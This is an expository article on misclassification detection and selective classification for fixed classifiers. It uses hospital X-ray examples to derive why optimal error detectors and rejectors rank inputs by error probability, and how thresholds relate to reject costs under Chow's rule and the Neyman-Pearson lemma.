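# Misclassification detection and selective classification: when detecting a classifier's errors and rejecting inputs are the same task

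## The two tasks and how they are defined

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Misclassification detection is the task of identifying which of those labels are wrong before anyone has checked them. Selective classification lets the classifier withhold some labels so that the ones it issues are wrong less often. Both are useful when a machine can handle most cases and a person can take the rest.

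Suppose a hospital has a trained neural network, now fixed, that classifies chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or other disease. On 1,000 new images it is right 900 times and wrong 100 times, but the hospital learns which labels were wrong only after a radiologist has read every image. For misclassification detection, the hospital needs a second program that marks each of the network's labels as probably right or probably wrong. For selective classification, it needs a program that either issues the label or withholds it and sends the image to the radiologist. The hospital may ignore a mark, which changes nothing by itself, but a withheld label takes up a radiologist's time.

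*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) applies the same arrangement outside medicine, to diatoms, which are microscopic algae that ecologists count by species to assess the state of a body of water. The classifier identifies a specimen if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a taxonomist does.

### Errors, scores and thresholds

Write x for an input, y for its true label and f(x) for the label that the classifier gives it. The error indicator is 1 when f(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call it the failure label, and it is the thing a detector tries to predict. Its value depends on y, which nobody has at the moment of prediction. What x alone can settle is the error probability,

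e(x) = P(y ≠ f(x) | x),

the chance that the prediction on x is wrong, given x. The average of e(x) over all inputs is the overall error rate π, which is one minus the classifier's accuracy. For the X-ray network π is 0.10.

Any single prediction is either right or wrong, but e(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because an input need not determine its label. Two patients with indistinguishable X-rays can have different diseases, so a label that is right for one is wrong for the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume that a perfect classifier exists, so that x determines y. Under that assumption, e(x) is 0 or 1 for every input, and the only difficulty is finding out which.

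Errors can also differ in price: a missed pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. For such cases Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, use the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of the prediction on x. It sums the loss of answering f(x) over the possible true labels, each weighted by its probability given x:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) · loss(y, f(x)).

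When every error costs 1 and every correct answer costs 0, r(x) is the same number as e(x).

A confidence score is a number attached to each prediction, higher when the prediction is judged more likely to be correct. A detector usually puts a threshold on this score and marks every prediction below it as wrong. A rejector decides whether to issue or withhold a prediction, usually also with a threshold. The definition of a confidence score doesn't guarantee that it reflects correctness well. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) measures a clinical model's performance on 25 conditions as the model rejects more and more of its low-confidence predictions. Rejection improved the measured performance less, and sometimes made it worse, where the model's probabilities for the positive class were further off.

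Now let the hospital set a threshold that withholds 150 of the 1,000 labels, with this result:

| | Issued | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, which in the table is 850 of 1,000, or 85%. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted predictions. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the selective risk is 20 of 850, or about 2.4%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct predictions that the system rejects, 70 of 900, or about 7.8%. The missed-error rate is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts, 20 of 100, or 20%.

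People who run such a system tend to care about coverage and selective risk. In the diatom study, coverage is the fraction of specimens that need no human attention, and selective risk is the expected proportion of misidentified specimens among them, which can then distort the ecological assessment built on the counts. The false rejection rate and the missed-error rate are the usual currency of detection. One can convert between the two pairs, but only with π in hand:

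coverage = (1 − π) × (1 − false rejection rate) + π × missed-error rate

selective risk = π × missed-error rate / coverage

The second line applies when every error has a loss of 1. The original papers use "false positive rate" in two ways. Jaeger and colleagues count correct predictions as positives, so their false positive rate is the missed-error rate. In papers that count errors as positives, it is the false rejection rate.

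### Logits, softmax and the Bayes classifier

A typical neural classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are its logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, class k receives

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the X-ray network produces logits of 4 for pneumonia, 2 for normal and 1 for other disease, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts pneumonia. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, is 0.844.

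A maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 84% does not necessarily mean that the classifier has an 84% chance of being right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that softmax uses the exponential function, which grows fast, so a small addition to a logit can change the output a great deal. It also reports that a network trained to classify handwritten digits gave its predicted class an average probability of 91% when the input was random noise. On real digits that the network got wrong, the average MSP was 86%.

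Softmax outputs are meant to approximate p(y | x), the true probability of each label given the input. The Bayes classifier uses these true probabilities to pick the label with the lowest expected loss for each input, which is the most probable label when all errors have the same loss. No classifier has a lower expected loss. It still errs, because even the most probable label is sometimes wrong. When it picks that label, its error probability on x is one minus the largest true class probability. For any other classifier, the error probability e(x) is one minus the true probability of the label it chose.

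If the softmax outputs equaled the true probabilities, the network would be the Bayes classifier for equal error costs, and its MSP would be exactly 1 − e(x). Real networks fall short of this ideal, but it is why Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, regard the MSP as the natural baseline.

### Two literatures

Work on rejection began about sixty years before work on misclassification detection. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how a machine should read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A magnetic head turned each character into an electrical signal, and worn print or noise in the device could make one character's signal look like another's. Chow's design had one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. It chose the channel with the lowest expected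 penalty, where a misreading had a larger penalty than a rejection, and a rejection a larger one than a correct reading. Chow also derived a version that doesn't use individual penalties and instead minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate.

Chow's 1970 paper, written at IBM, studies the trade-off between errors and rejections. A rejected pattern goes to a second scan or to manual inspection, so rejection turns would-be errors into extra work. Some rejected readings would have been correct, so the exchange is "seldom one for one". Chow showed that the best rule rejects an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold. His error rate is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, whereas selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. This difference matters when comparing figures across the decades. In the X-ray example,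 Chow's error rate is 20 of 1,000, or 2.0%, and the selective risk is 2.4%.

The name "selective classification" comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener, who adopted it for what was earlier called classification with a reject option. By their account, most earlier work added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method, on the principle that a classifier in doubt should refuse to answer. They wanted to know which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve, and they began with the extreme requirement that no issued prediction may ever be wrong. If the learner has a finite set of candidate classifiers, one of them perfect, it can meet this requirement by keeping every candidate that fits the training data and issuing a prediction only where all of those agree. With infinitely many candidates, the learner may have to reject everything, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution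 of inputs for which this happens with linear classifiers. Their rule determines the classifier and the rejector together, without setting a threshold on a confidence score.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) add a rejector to a network that has already been trained. They avoid explicit costs because they think people can seldom specify them, as with the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Instead, the user chooses a tolerable error rate, and the method looks for a threshold that keeps selective risk below it with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. They propose medicine as one use, with human experts handling the rejections.

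Error detection for deep networks began separately, with a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. They called the task "error and success prediction" and asked whether one can predict that a trained classifier will get a particular held-out example wrong. Their motivating example was a diagnostic model that should flag difficult cases for a human. They also studied the detection of out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. To test error detection, they split a trained network's test predictions into correct and wrong ones and measured how well the MSP distinguished the two groups. A randomly drawn correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly drawn wrong one 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 87% of the time on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The MSP was also a usable signal for film reviews, news articles and part-of-speech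 tagging. It can therefore separate correct predictions from wrong ones fairly well even when it is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct.

Both lines of work on deep networks started from much the same medical use and the same score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Geifman and El-Yaniv call this score "softmax response". They describe it as long-standing folklore among neural network researchers and trace its explicit use for rejection to papers from 1995 and 2000. Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel cite no work on rejection, and Geifman and El-Yaniv, writing some months later, do not cite them.

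Error detection is also called "failure prediction" and "ordinal ranking", and Cattelan and Silva treat these as equivalent terms for essentially the same problem that selective classification studies. Jaeger and colleagues use "failure detection" more broadly, to cover misclassification detection, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and the measurement of predictive uncertainty. They found that these four research fields seldom tested their methods against one another. Franc and colleagues point out that many papers propose an uncertainty score without stating a rejection problem, then evaluate the score with the risk and coverage measures used for such problems.

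### What each task is judged on

As defined, the two tasks differ in what counts as success. In misclassification detection, the classifier is taken as given, and the detector is judged by how well it separates correct predictions from wrong ones, regardless of how many are wrong. The most common detection measure, which averages over all thresholds, therefore does not reflect the classifier's accuracy, as Cattelan and Silva note. In selective classification, the classifier and rejector are judged together, by their risk and coverage.

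Suppose a second hospital has a weaker network that gets 300 of 1,000 images wrong, but its detector is exactly as good as the first hospital's, missing 20% of the errors and rejecting 7.8% of the correct predictions. The second system issues about 706 labels, of which 60 are wrong, so its selective risk is about 8.5%, compared with 2.4% at the first hospital. Its radiologists also have nearly twice as many images to read.

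A selective classifier can thus improve because its classifier makes fewer errors or because its rejector detects more of them. Jaeger and colleagues describe selective classification as both preventing and detecting failures. Error detection covers only the second of these. It also becomes awkward to measure when a new confidence score requires retraining the classifier, because retraining changes the errors to be detected.

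None of this makes the two tasks different for the first hospital, because its network will not change. It has one classifier and one set of errors, and it can use the same score and threshold for either task. Under what conditions does the best solution to one task also solve the other?

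## Why the best detector and the best rejector rank inputs the same way

For a fixed classifier whose errors are all equally serious, the best detector and the best rejector both rank inputs by error probability e(x). They flag or reject the inputs with the highest e(x) first, though they may stop at different points in the ranking.

Suppose a hospital's network labels 100 X-rays. The images fall into four groups, from A (sharpest) to D (most blurred), and within a group, nothing about an image helps predict whether its label is right. The last two columns give expected numbers.

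| Group | Images | Error probability e(x) | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 49 |
| B | 30 | 0.10 | 3 | 27 |
| C | 15 | 0.40 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |

In all, 13 of the 100 labels are wrong, so π is 0.13. Most of the labels in group D are wrong. This can happen even with a Bayes classifier when there are three possible labels, because the most probable one may have a probability of only 0.40.

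### The best detector

A detector that marks every label as correct is right 87 times out of 100 but finds no errors, so counting all mistakes alike is a poor way to choose a detector. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes an alternative. Ordinary classification minimises the sum of two error rates, each weighted by how common its class is, whereas the Neyman–Pearson approach limits one rate and minimises the other. For a detector, these are the false rejection rate, α, and the missed-error rate, β. The hospital might accept false alarms on up to 13% of the correct labels and choose the detector that then misses the fewest errors.

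Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the general problem in 1933, for statistical tests that choose between two hypotheses. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply their lemma to a classifier's predictions, where one hypothesis is that the prediction is correct and the other that it is wrong. Let p(x | correct) be the distribution of inputs among the correct predictions, and p(x | wrong) their distribution among the wrong ones. The lemma concerns all rules with a false rejection rate of at most α. Among these, the lowest missed-error rate belongs to a rule that rejects x when the likelihood ratio

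p(x | wrong) / p(x | correct)

is above some threshold t and accepts x when the ratio is below t. If many inputs lie exactly at t, the rule may have to accept some of them at random to bring its false rejection rate to α.

To prove this, let a\*(x) be the probability with which the threshold rule accepts x, and a(x) the probability with which some rival rule does. Then for every x,

[p(x | wrong) − t · p(x | correct)] · [a(x) − a\*(x)] ≥ 0.

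Where the first bracket is negative, the ratio is below t, so a\*(x) is 1 and the second bracket cannot be positive. Where the first bracket is positive, a\*(x) is 0 and the second bracket cannot be negative. Now add up the left-hand side over all x. The sum of p(x | wrong) · a(x) is the share of errors that the rival accepts, which is β, and the sum of p(x | correct) · a(x) is the share of correct predictions that it accepts, which is 1 − α. With asterisks for the threshold rule's rates, the result is

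β − β\* ≥ t · (α\* − α).

If the rival rejects no more correct predictions than the threshold rule does, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so the rival misses at least as many errors.

The link to e(x) comes from Bayes' rule, which gives

p(x | wrong) = p(x) · e(x) / π

p(x | correct) = p(x) · (1 − e(x)) / (1 − π).

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(x):

p(x | wrong) / p(x | correct) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] · [(1 − π) / π].

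The first factor is the odds that the prediction on x is wrong, which rise with e(x). The second is the same for every input. A threshold on the likelihood ratio is therefore equivalent to a threshold on e(x), and the best detector marks the predictions with the highest error probability as wrong.

In the example, the constant factor is 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. The likelihood ratios for groups A to D are 0.14, 0.74, 4.46 and 10.04. A detector that marks groups C and D as wrong raises 11 false alarms and catches 9 of the 13 errors. One that marks group D and a third of group B also raises 11 false alarms but catches only 4 errors.

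Because only the order of the inputs matters, any score that increases with the likelihood ratio works as well as the ratio itself, which Heng and Soh state as a corollary. A confidence score can therefore be a poor estimate of 1 − e(x) and still make an ideal detector. A detector also doesn't need π to rank inputs, since π affects only the constant. Heng and Soh's proofs use the probability of a correct prediction given x where they should use the density p(x | correct), but this is harmless because the missing factor doesn't change the order. Methods can estimate either side of the equation. DOCTOR, a detector published in 2021, estimates the odds of error from softmax outputs, while Heng and Soh also estimate the likelihood ratio from a network's internal features.

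### The best rejector

A hospital that withholds labels will probably state its needs as a coverage or a selective risk. It may set a maximum selective risk and want as many labels as possible within it, which is the bounded-improvement model. If its radiologists can read only so many images, it may instead set a minimum coverage and want the lowest selective risk, which is the bounded-abstention model. Tadeusz Pietraszek introduced both models in 2005, for two-class classifiers and a particular family of rejection rules. Franc and colleagues present the bounded-abstention model as new in their 2021 preprint, where they call it "bounded-coverage". In the 2023 journal version, they call it "bounded-abstention" and credit Pietraszek.

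The proof for a minimum coverage is nearly the same as the proof of the lemma. Let a\* be the rule that accepts inputs in order of increasing e(x) until it reaches the required coverage, and let t be the error probability at which it stops. For any rival rule a with the same coverage,

[e(x) − t] · [a(x) − a\*(x)] ≥ 0

at every x, for the same reason as before. Average this over all inputs. The terms with t cancel because the two coverages are equal, and what remains is that the rival accepts at least as many errors. At equal coverage, its selective risk is then at least as high. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), a paper about finding wrong entries in databases of linked facts, gives the proof in this form and calls it standard.

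The argument also holds for a rival with more coverage than required. Randomly withholding some of its accepted labels until its coverage falls to the required level doesn't change its expected selective risk, so the comparison still applies.

A threshold on e(x) also solves the bounded-improvement model, which maximizes coverage under a limit on selective risk. At the highest coverage that any rule can reach within the limit, accepting inputs in order of e(x) gives the lowest possible selective risk, as just proved, so this rule also stays within the limit.

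Franc and colleagues prove both results for the conditional risk r(x), which also covers errors of unequal cost, and for any fixed classifier, whether or not it is the Bayes classifier. In both models, an optimal rule is to

- accept x if r(x) < γ,
- accept x with probability τ if r(x) = γ,
- reject x if r(x) > γ.

The threshold γ and the probability τ depend on the model, the target and the data distribution. Franc and Prusa showed in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019) that the bounded-improvement model has the same class of optimal rules as the older model with an explicit reject cost.

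The theorems also include the converse, that every optimal rule has this form, apart from differences on a set of inputs with probability zero. Among inputs exactly at the threshold, only the share that the rule accepts matters.

Under the optimal rule, a hospital with a target risk of 5% issues the labels in both group A and group B, even though 10% of the labels in group B are wrong. The lower error rate in group A offsets the higher one in group B, so the two groups together have 4 errors in 80 labels, which is exactly 5%. Withholding every label with an error probability above 5% would needlessly limit the hospital to the 50 labels in group A, with a selective risk of 2%. In the solution of Franc and colleagues, the threshold on r(x) is never lower than the target risk.

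With a target of 8%, the hospital can issue groups A and B and half of group C, for an expected 7 errors in 87.5 labels. It can choose any half of group C, since nothing distinguishes those images. When r(x) varies continuously, ties have zero probability and the rule needs no random choices, but finite test sets can still contain tied scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the risk over random orderings of the tied examples, so their original order doesn't affect the result.

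### Converting the error rates into risk and coverage

The Neyman–Pearson lemma keeps the false rejection rate fixed, while the two rejection models fix coverage or selective risk. The formulas given earlier connect these quantities. They follow from the fact that a rule accepts a share 1 − α of the correct predictions and a share β of the wrong ones:

coverage = (1 − π)(1 − α) + πβ

selective risk = πβ / coverage.

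One can also go the other way:

β = coverage × selective risk / π

α = 1 − coverage × (1 − selective risk) / (1 − π).

For a classifier with a known π, each pair of detection rates thus corresponds to exactly one pair of coverage and selective risk, as long as the rule accepts something. In the example, the possible cut-offs between groups are:

| Rejected groups | α | β | Coverage | Selective risk |
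|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.130 |
| D | 0.023 | 0.769 | 0.95 | 0.105 |
| C and D | 0.126 | 0.308 | 0.80 | 0.050 |
| B, C and D | 0.437 | 0.077 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

In the third row, for instance, the rule rejects 11 of the 87 correct labels and accepts 4 of the 13 wrong ones. It accepts 80 of the 100 labels in total, so its coverage is 0.80, and 4 of those 80 are wrong, so its selective risk is 0.05.

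At a fixed coverage, α and β rise or fall together, because a rule that catches one more error must issue one more correct label to keep its coverage the same. The rule with the lowest selective risk at a given coverage therefore also has the lowest missed-error rate and the lowest false rejection rate at that coverage. Heng and Soh skip this step and conclude directly from the lemma, which keeps α fixed, that the selective risk is lowest at every coverage. Their conclusion holds because both problems have the same solution.

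### Comparing scores that are not ideal

In practice, nobody has the ideal ranking, so we choose between imperfect scores. If one score is at least as good as the other at every threshold, it is still the preferred choice for both detecting errors and rejecting inputs.

A score's error-detection curve plots β against α as the threshold moves from accepting everything to rejecting everything. It is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve turned upside down, so lower is better. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and lower is better there too. If rules break ties at random, they can reach every false rejection rate and every coverage. In that case, for two scores S and T for the same classifier, the error-detection curve of S is nowhere above that of T if and only if the risk–coverage curve of S is nowhere above that of T.

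Suppose first that S has the better error-detection curve. At any given coverage, T has some false rejection rate. At that same rate, S accepts as many correct predictions as T and no more wrong ones, so the coverage of S is equal or lower. Lowering the threshold of S until the coverages match can only add to the correct predictions it accepts, so S then accepts at least as many of them as T. Since both now accept the same total number of predictions, S accepts no more wrong ones than T, and its selective risk is no higher.

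Suppose instead that S has the better risk–coverage curve. For any false rejection rate, let T operate at that rate and let S operate at the same coverage as T. S then accepts no more errors than T, and hence at least as many correct predictions. Raising the threshold of S until its false rejection rate equals that of T cannot admit more errors, so the missed-error rate of S is no higher than that of T.

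Let S be the ideal score for the X-rays, and let T be a score that swaps groups B and C, accepting the groups in the order A, C, B, D. When T accepts groups A and C, it gives 58 correct labels and 7 wrong ones. S gives 58 correct labels with only 2 wrong ones by accepting group A and a third of group B. If S instead accepts group A and half of group B, it matches T's coverage of 65 labels, with a selective risk of 3.8% against 10.8% for T. The two scores perform equally well at 50 labels and at 95, where both have accepted the same groups.

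*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves a result closely related to this one, that one curve dominates another in ROC space if and only if it dominates in precision–recall space. If correct predictions count as positives and accepting a prediction means calling it correct, then precision is one minus the selective risk and recall is one minus the false rejection rate. A risk–coverage curve contains the same information but uses coverage instead of recall.

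They also warn against joining points in precision–recall space with straight lines, and the same warning applies to risk–coverage curves. In the example, a straight line between the risk–coverage points at 80% and 95% coverage gives a selective risk of 7.8% at the midpoint, but a rule that accepts half of group C has a risk of 8.0% at the same coverage. The error is small here, but a straight line in one plot is generally not straight in the other.

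None of this determines which score to choose when two scores' curves cross. Each score is then better at some thresholds, and either can do better on a metric that summarises the whole curve. Davis and Goadrich note that an algorithm that optimises the area under the ROC curve is not guaranteed to optimise the area under the precision–recall curve.

### One theorem for detection and rejection

The proofs for detection and rejection look alike because both problems are cases of a more general one, which Průša and Franc (2024) solve in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*. As they point out, fourteen years passed between the formulation of the two rejection models and the first derivation of their optimal rules, and a general theorem makes such derivations much quicker.

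Their problem has three non-negative functions of the input, here called u, v and w, and asks for acceptance probabilities a(x) that

minimise Σ u(x) a(x), subject to Σ v(x) a(x) ≥ δ and Σ w(x) a(x) ≤ σ.

Integrals replace the sums when inputs are continuous. The accepted inputs should contain as little as possible of u and at least a required amount of v, and w allows for a limit on a second unwanted quantity. The theorem states that for every optimal rule there are numbers t and μ such that the rule accepts x when

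u(x)/v(x) + μ · w(x)/v(x)

is below t and rejects x when it is above t. Without the second limit, the score is simply u(x)/v(x).

For detection, u(x) is p(x | wrong) and v(x) is p(x | correct), so the score is the likelihood ratio. For the bounded-abstention model, u(x) is p(x) · e(x) and v(x) is p(x), so the score is e(x). The bounded-improvement model reduces to the bounded-abstention model, as described above.

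An optimal rule accepts the inputs with the lowest score u(x)/v(x) first. For a rejector, this score is the number of errors per label issued. For a detector, it is the number of errors per correct label let through. In group C, 15 labels contain 6 errors, so the score is 0.40 for the rejector and 0.67 for the detector. In group D, the scores are 0.60 and 1.50. The two scores differ, but they always rank inputs the same way, because e(x)/(1 − e(x)) rises whenever e(x) does.

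*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves a version in which each accepted input earns a reward. A rule collects the most reward within a limit on the expected loss from accepted inputs by accepting those with the lowest ratio of loss to reward. This ratio is e(x) if every issued label earns a reward of 1, and e(x)/(1 − e(x)) if only correct labels do. The limit applies to errors as a share of all inputs, as in Chow's work, rather than as a share of accepted inputs.

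Průša and Franc prove their theorem directly, without the Lagrange multipliers common in such problems, and it holds for both discrete and continuous inputs. For tied inputs, the theorem is slightly weaker than the classical lemma, because it allows the acceptance probability to vary from input to input, while the lemma needs only one probability for all of them. The function w lets the theorem also cover inputs from outside the training distribution, which add a second term to the score. They leave open whether the result extends to further constraints of this kind.

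### What the equivalence assumes

The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The classifier is fixed, so that both tasks deal with the same errors. If two classifiers differ in accuracy, their risk–coverage curves differ for that reason as well. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) notes that a more accurate model gets a lower area under the curve regardless of how well its score ranks inputs.
- All errors cost the same. If they don't, the best rejector ranks inputs by r(x), while a detector, which has only to tell wrong labels from correct ones, still ranks them by e(x).
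- All rejections cost the same. Coverage counts every withheld label once, whether the radiologist needs one minute for the image or twenty.
- All the rates refer to one population of inputs. If the hospital starts to receive more blurred images and e(x) stays the same within each group, the ranking survives, but π changes and so does the conversion between the rates. If e(x) itself changes, the old ranking may no longer be the best.
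- The error probability e(x) is known, or at least the order in which it puts the inputs.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the accuracy lost when this assumption fails. This loss, called the ranking error, is the accuracy on the inputs that the ideal ranking accepts minus the accuracy on those that the actual score accepts at the same coverage. For the score that confuses groups B and C, the ranking error at 65% coverage is about 6.9 percentage points. By the conversion above, this confusion also raises the missed-error rate and the false rejection rate at that coverage.

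The ideal ranking depends on what x includes. Suppose a rejector can recognise groups A and D but can't tell B from C. It has to treat the 45 images in B and C alike, with an error probability of 9/45, or 0.20. At 80% coverage its best selective risk is 8.75%, compared with 5% for a rejector that can tell them apart. At 50% and 95% coverage the missing information makes no difference. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* proves in general that additional information never raises the lowest achievable selective risk at any coverage, though it does not always lower it. At full coverage it cannot help, because every rule accepts every input.

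Some papers compare scores with a stricter ideal, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot use this ideal as their upper bound and state that it assumes labels without noise, so that all errors are avoidable in principle. Under this ideal, the X-ray network could issue up to 87 labels without an error. But if the group is all that is known about an image, no detector or rejector can separate the 4 errors among the 80 labels in groups A and B from the correct labels in the same group.

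## Choosing the threshold: when an optimal detector also minimises the cost of abstaining

Ranking the X-rays by error probability determines which labels to withhold first, but not how many to withhold. For an error detector, that number depends on how its designer weighs false alarms against missed errors, while for a hospital it depends on how the hospital weighs a radiologist's time against a wrong label. Two systems with the same perfect ranking can therefore differ on whether to withhold the labels for half the images.

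### Chow's rule

Suppose that an issued label costs 1 if it is wrong and nothing if it is correct, and that a withheld label costs a fixed amount d either way. This d is the reject cost. If a rule accepts x with probability a(x), its abstention cost, meaning the expected cost of accepted errors plus the expected cost of rejections, is

Σ p(x) · [a(x) · e(x) + (1 − a(x)) · d] = d + Σ p(x) · a(x) · [e(x) − d].

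The d on the right-hand side is the cost of rejecting everything. Accepting x lowers the total if e(x) is below d and raises it if e(x) is above d, so Chow's rule minimises the total by rejecting x when e(x) > d. For a Bayes classifier, this means rejecting an input when its largest class probability is below 1 − d.

In the example with four groups of X-rays, let d be 0.05, so that one wrong label costs as much as 20 readings by a radiologist.

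| Rejected groups | Wrong labels issued per 100 | Labels withheld per 100 | Abstention cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 0 | 0.130 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 0.1025 |
| C and D | 4 | 20 | 0.050 |
| B, C and D | 1 | 50 | 0.035 |
| all | 0 | 100 | 0.050 |

Chow's rule accepts only group A, at a cost of 0.035. It rejects group B, even though the labels there are right 90% of the time, because the expected cost of accepting them is higher than the cost of abstaining.

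Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. When the threshold on e(x) drops past 0.10, the rule starts rejecting group B. The rejection rate rises by 30 percentage points, and the share of inputs that are accepted and misclassified falls by a tenth of that, or 3 points. The threshold is thus the number of errors avoided per additional rejection, and rejecting more is worthwhile as long as that number exceeds d.

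Choosing the threshold this way requires the value of e(x), while ranking inputs requires only its order. Suppose an overconfident network gives the labels in group B a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.96 instead of the correct 0.90, and those in group A an even higher one. The ranking is unchanged, but a threshold of 0.95 now accepts group B and the cost rises to 0.050. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help if the network is overconfident about pneumonia but not about normal images. If the distortion is the same everywhere, moving the single threshold is enough.

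### Three optimal detectors

To make as few labelling mistakes as possible, a detector should mark the prediction on x as wrong when e(x) > 1/2, because marking it as wrong is a mistake with probability 1 − e(x) and marking it as correct is a mistake with probability e(x). In the example, this detector marks only group D as wrong and makes 12 mistakes per 100 images, only slightly fewer than the 13 it would make by marking nothing. If the hospital withholds the labels it marks, the abstention cost is 0.1025, almost three times the minimum. With two classes and a Bayes classifier, e(x) never exceeds 1/2, so this detector never marks anything.

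Minimising the sum of the false rejection rate α and the missed-error rate β avoids that problem, because each rate is a share of its own group, however rare errors are. Proposition 3.1 of Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, gives the lowest possible sum:

α + β ≥ 1 − ½ Σ | p(x | wrong) − p(x | correct) |.

Each rejected x adds p(x | correct) to α + β, and each accepted x adds p(x | wrong). The sum is smallest when the smaller of the two is added at every x, so the optimal detector rejects x when the likelihood ratio is above 1. This is equivalent to e(x) > π, by the conversion derived earlier. In the example, the detector rejects groups C and D, and α + β is 0.43.

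At d = 0.05, using this detector gives an average loss of 0.050 per image, the same as having radiologists read every image. Accepting group A reduces the loss by the equivalent of 1.5 errors per 100 images, but accepting group B increases it by the same amount.

*DOCTOR* uses γ for two different thresholds, which are easy to confuse. In the proposition, γ is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so γ = 1 means e(x) > π. In the definition of the practical detectors, it is a threshold on the estimated odds of error, so setting γ = 1 in the MSP version gives e(x) > 1/2, the rule with the fewest labelling mistakes.

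A Neyman–Pearson detector's threshold is set by a chosen false rejection rate. If the hospital allows 5% of correct labels to be rejected, the detector rejects group D and about a quarter of group C, at an abstention cost of 0.089. To match Chow's decision, the hospital would have to allow a false rejection rate of 43.7%. That rate is right when an error costs 20 times as much as a reading, even though it looks absurdly high.

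### The matching condition

The abstention cost can also be written in terms of α and β. Accepted errors make up a share πβ of all inputs, and rejections a share (1 − π)α + π(1 − β), so

abstention cost = dπ + d(1 − π)α + (1 − d)πβ.

The first term is the same for every rule. The rest is a weighted sum of the two detection error rates, in which a false rejection costs d and a missed error costs 1 − d, because catching the error would itself have cost a reading. As before, the way to minimise the sum is to take the smaller contribution at every x. This means rejecting x when the likelihood ratio exceeds

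γ = d(1 − π) / ((1 − d)π).

A detector that uses this threshold has the lowest abstention cost of any rule. For d = 0.05 and π = 0.13, γ is 0.35. The likelihood ratio is 0.14 in group A and 0.74 in group B, so any threshold between these two values also achieves the minimum here. If e(x) varied continuously, any other threshold would generally have a higher abstention cost.

The detector that minimises α + β uses γ = 1, which sets the right threshold only if d = π. A hospital has no economic reason to expect the cost of a reading, relative to that of a wrong label, to equal the network's error rate. Even if the two were equal, a better network would lower π and they would no longer match. The detector with the fewest labelling mistakes has the right threshold when d = 1/2, meaning a wrong label costs only as much as two readings. A Neyman–Pearson detector has the right threshold when its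 α happens to equal the share of correct predictions with e(x) above d.

One can also use the condition backwards, to find the price implied by a threshold already in use:

d = γπ / (1 − π + γπ).

A hospital that withholds labels at a likelihood ratio of 4 acts as if a reading were 0.37 times as bad as an error, though the people who set the threshold may not realise this.

### Ties and random acceptance

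With a fixed reject cost, the total cost is the same whether the rule accepts or rejects an input with e(x) = d, because e(x) − d is zero. If a reading cost 0.40, the hospital would pay 0.12 per image whether it accepted or rejected group C. Franc and colleagues note that this model therefore always has an optimal rule without randomness.

By contrast, accepting or rejecting whole groups may not exactly meet a limit on coverage or selective risk. Suppose the hospital must issue at least 90% of its labels. Groups A and B contain only 80% of them, and adding all of group C brings coverage to 95% and selective risk to 10.5%. Accepting a random two thirds of group C instead gives exactly 90% coverage, with a selective risk of 8.9%.

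A reject cost of 0.05 applies to each label separately and excludes group B, whereas a selective-risk target of 5% lets group A's lower error rate offset group B's higher one.

### Setting a threshold from labelled images

Nobody knows e(x), so the hospital sets a threshold on a confidence score, using calibration images that radiologists have labelled and the network has not trained on. With a fixed reject cost, the hospital computes the average cost at each threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest average cost. If the score ranks inputs well, a small error in the threshold affects only inputs whose e(x) is near d, for which accepting and rejecting have about the same expected cost.

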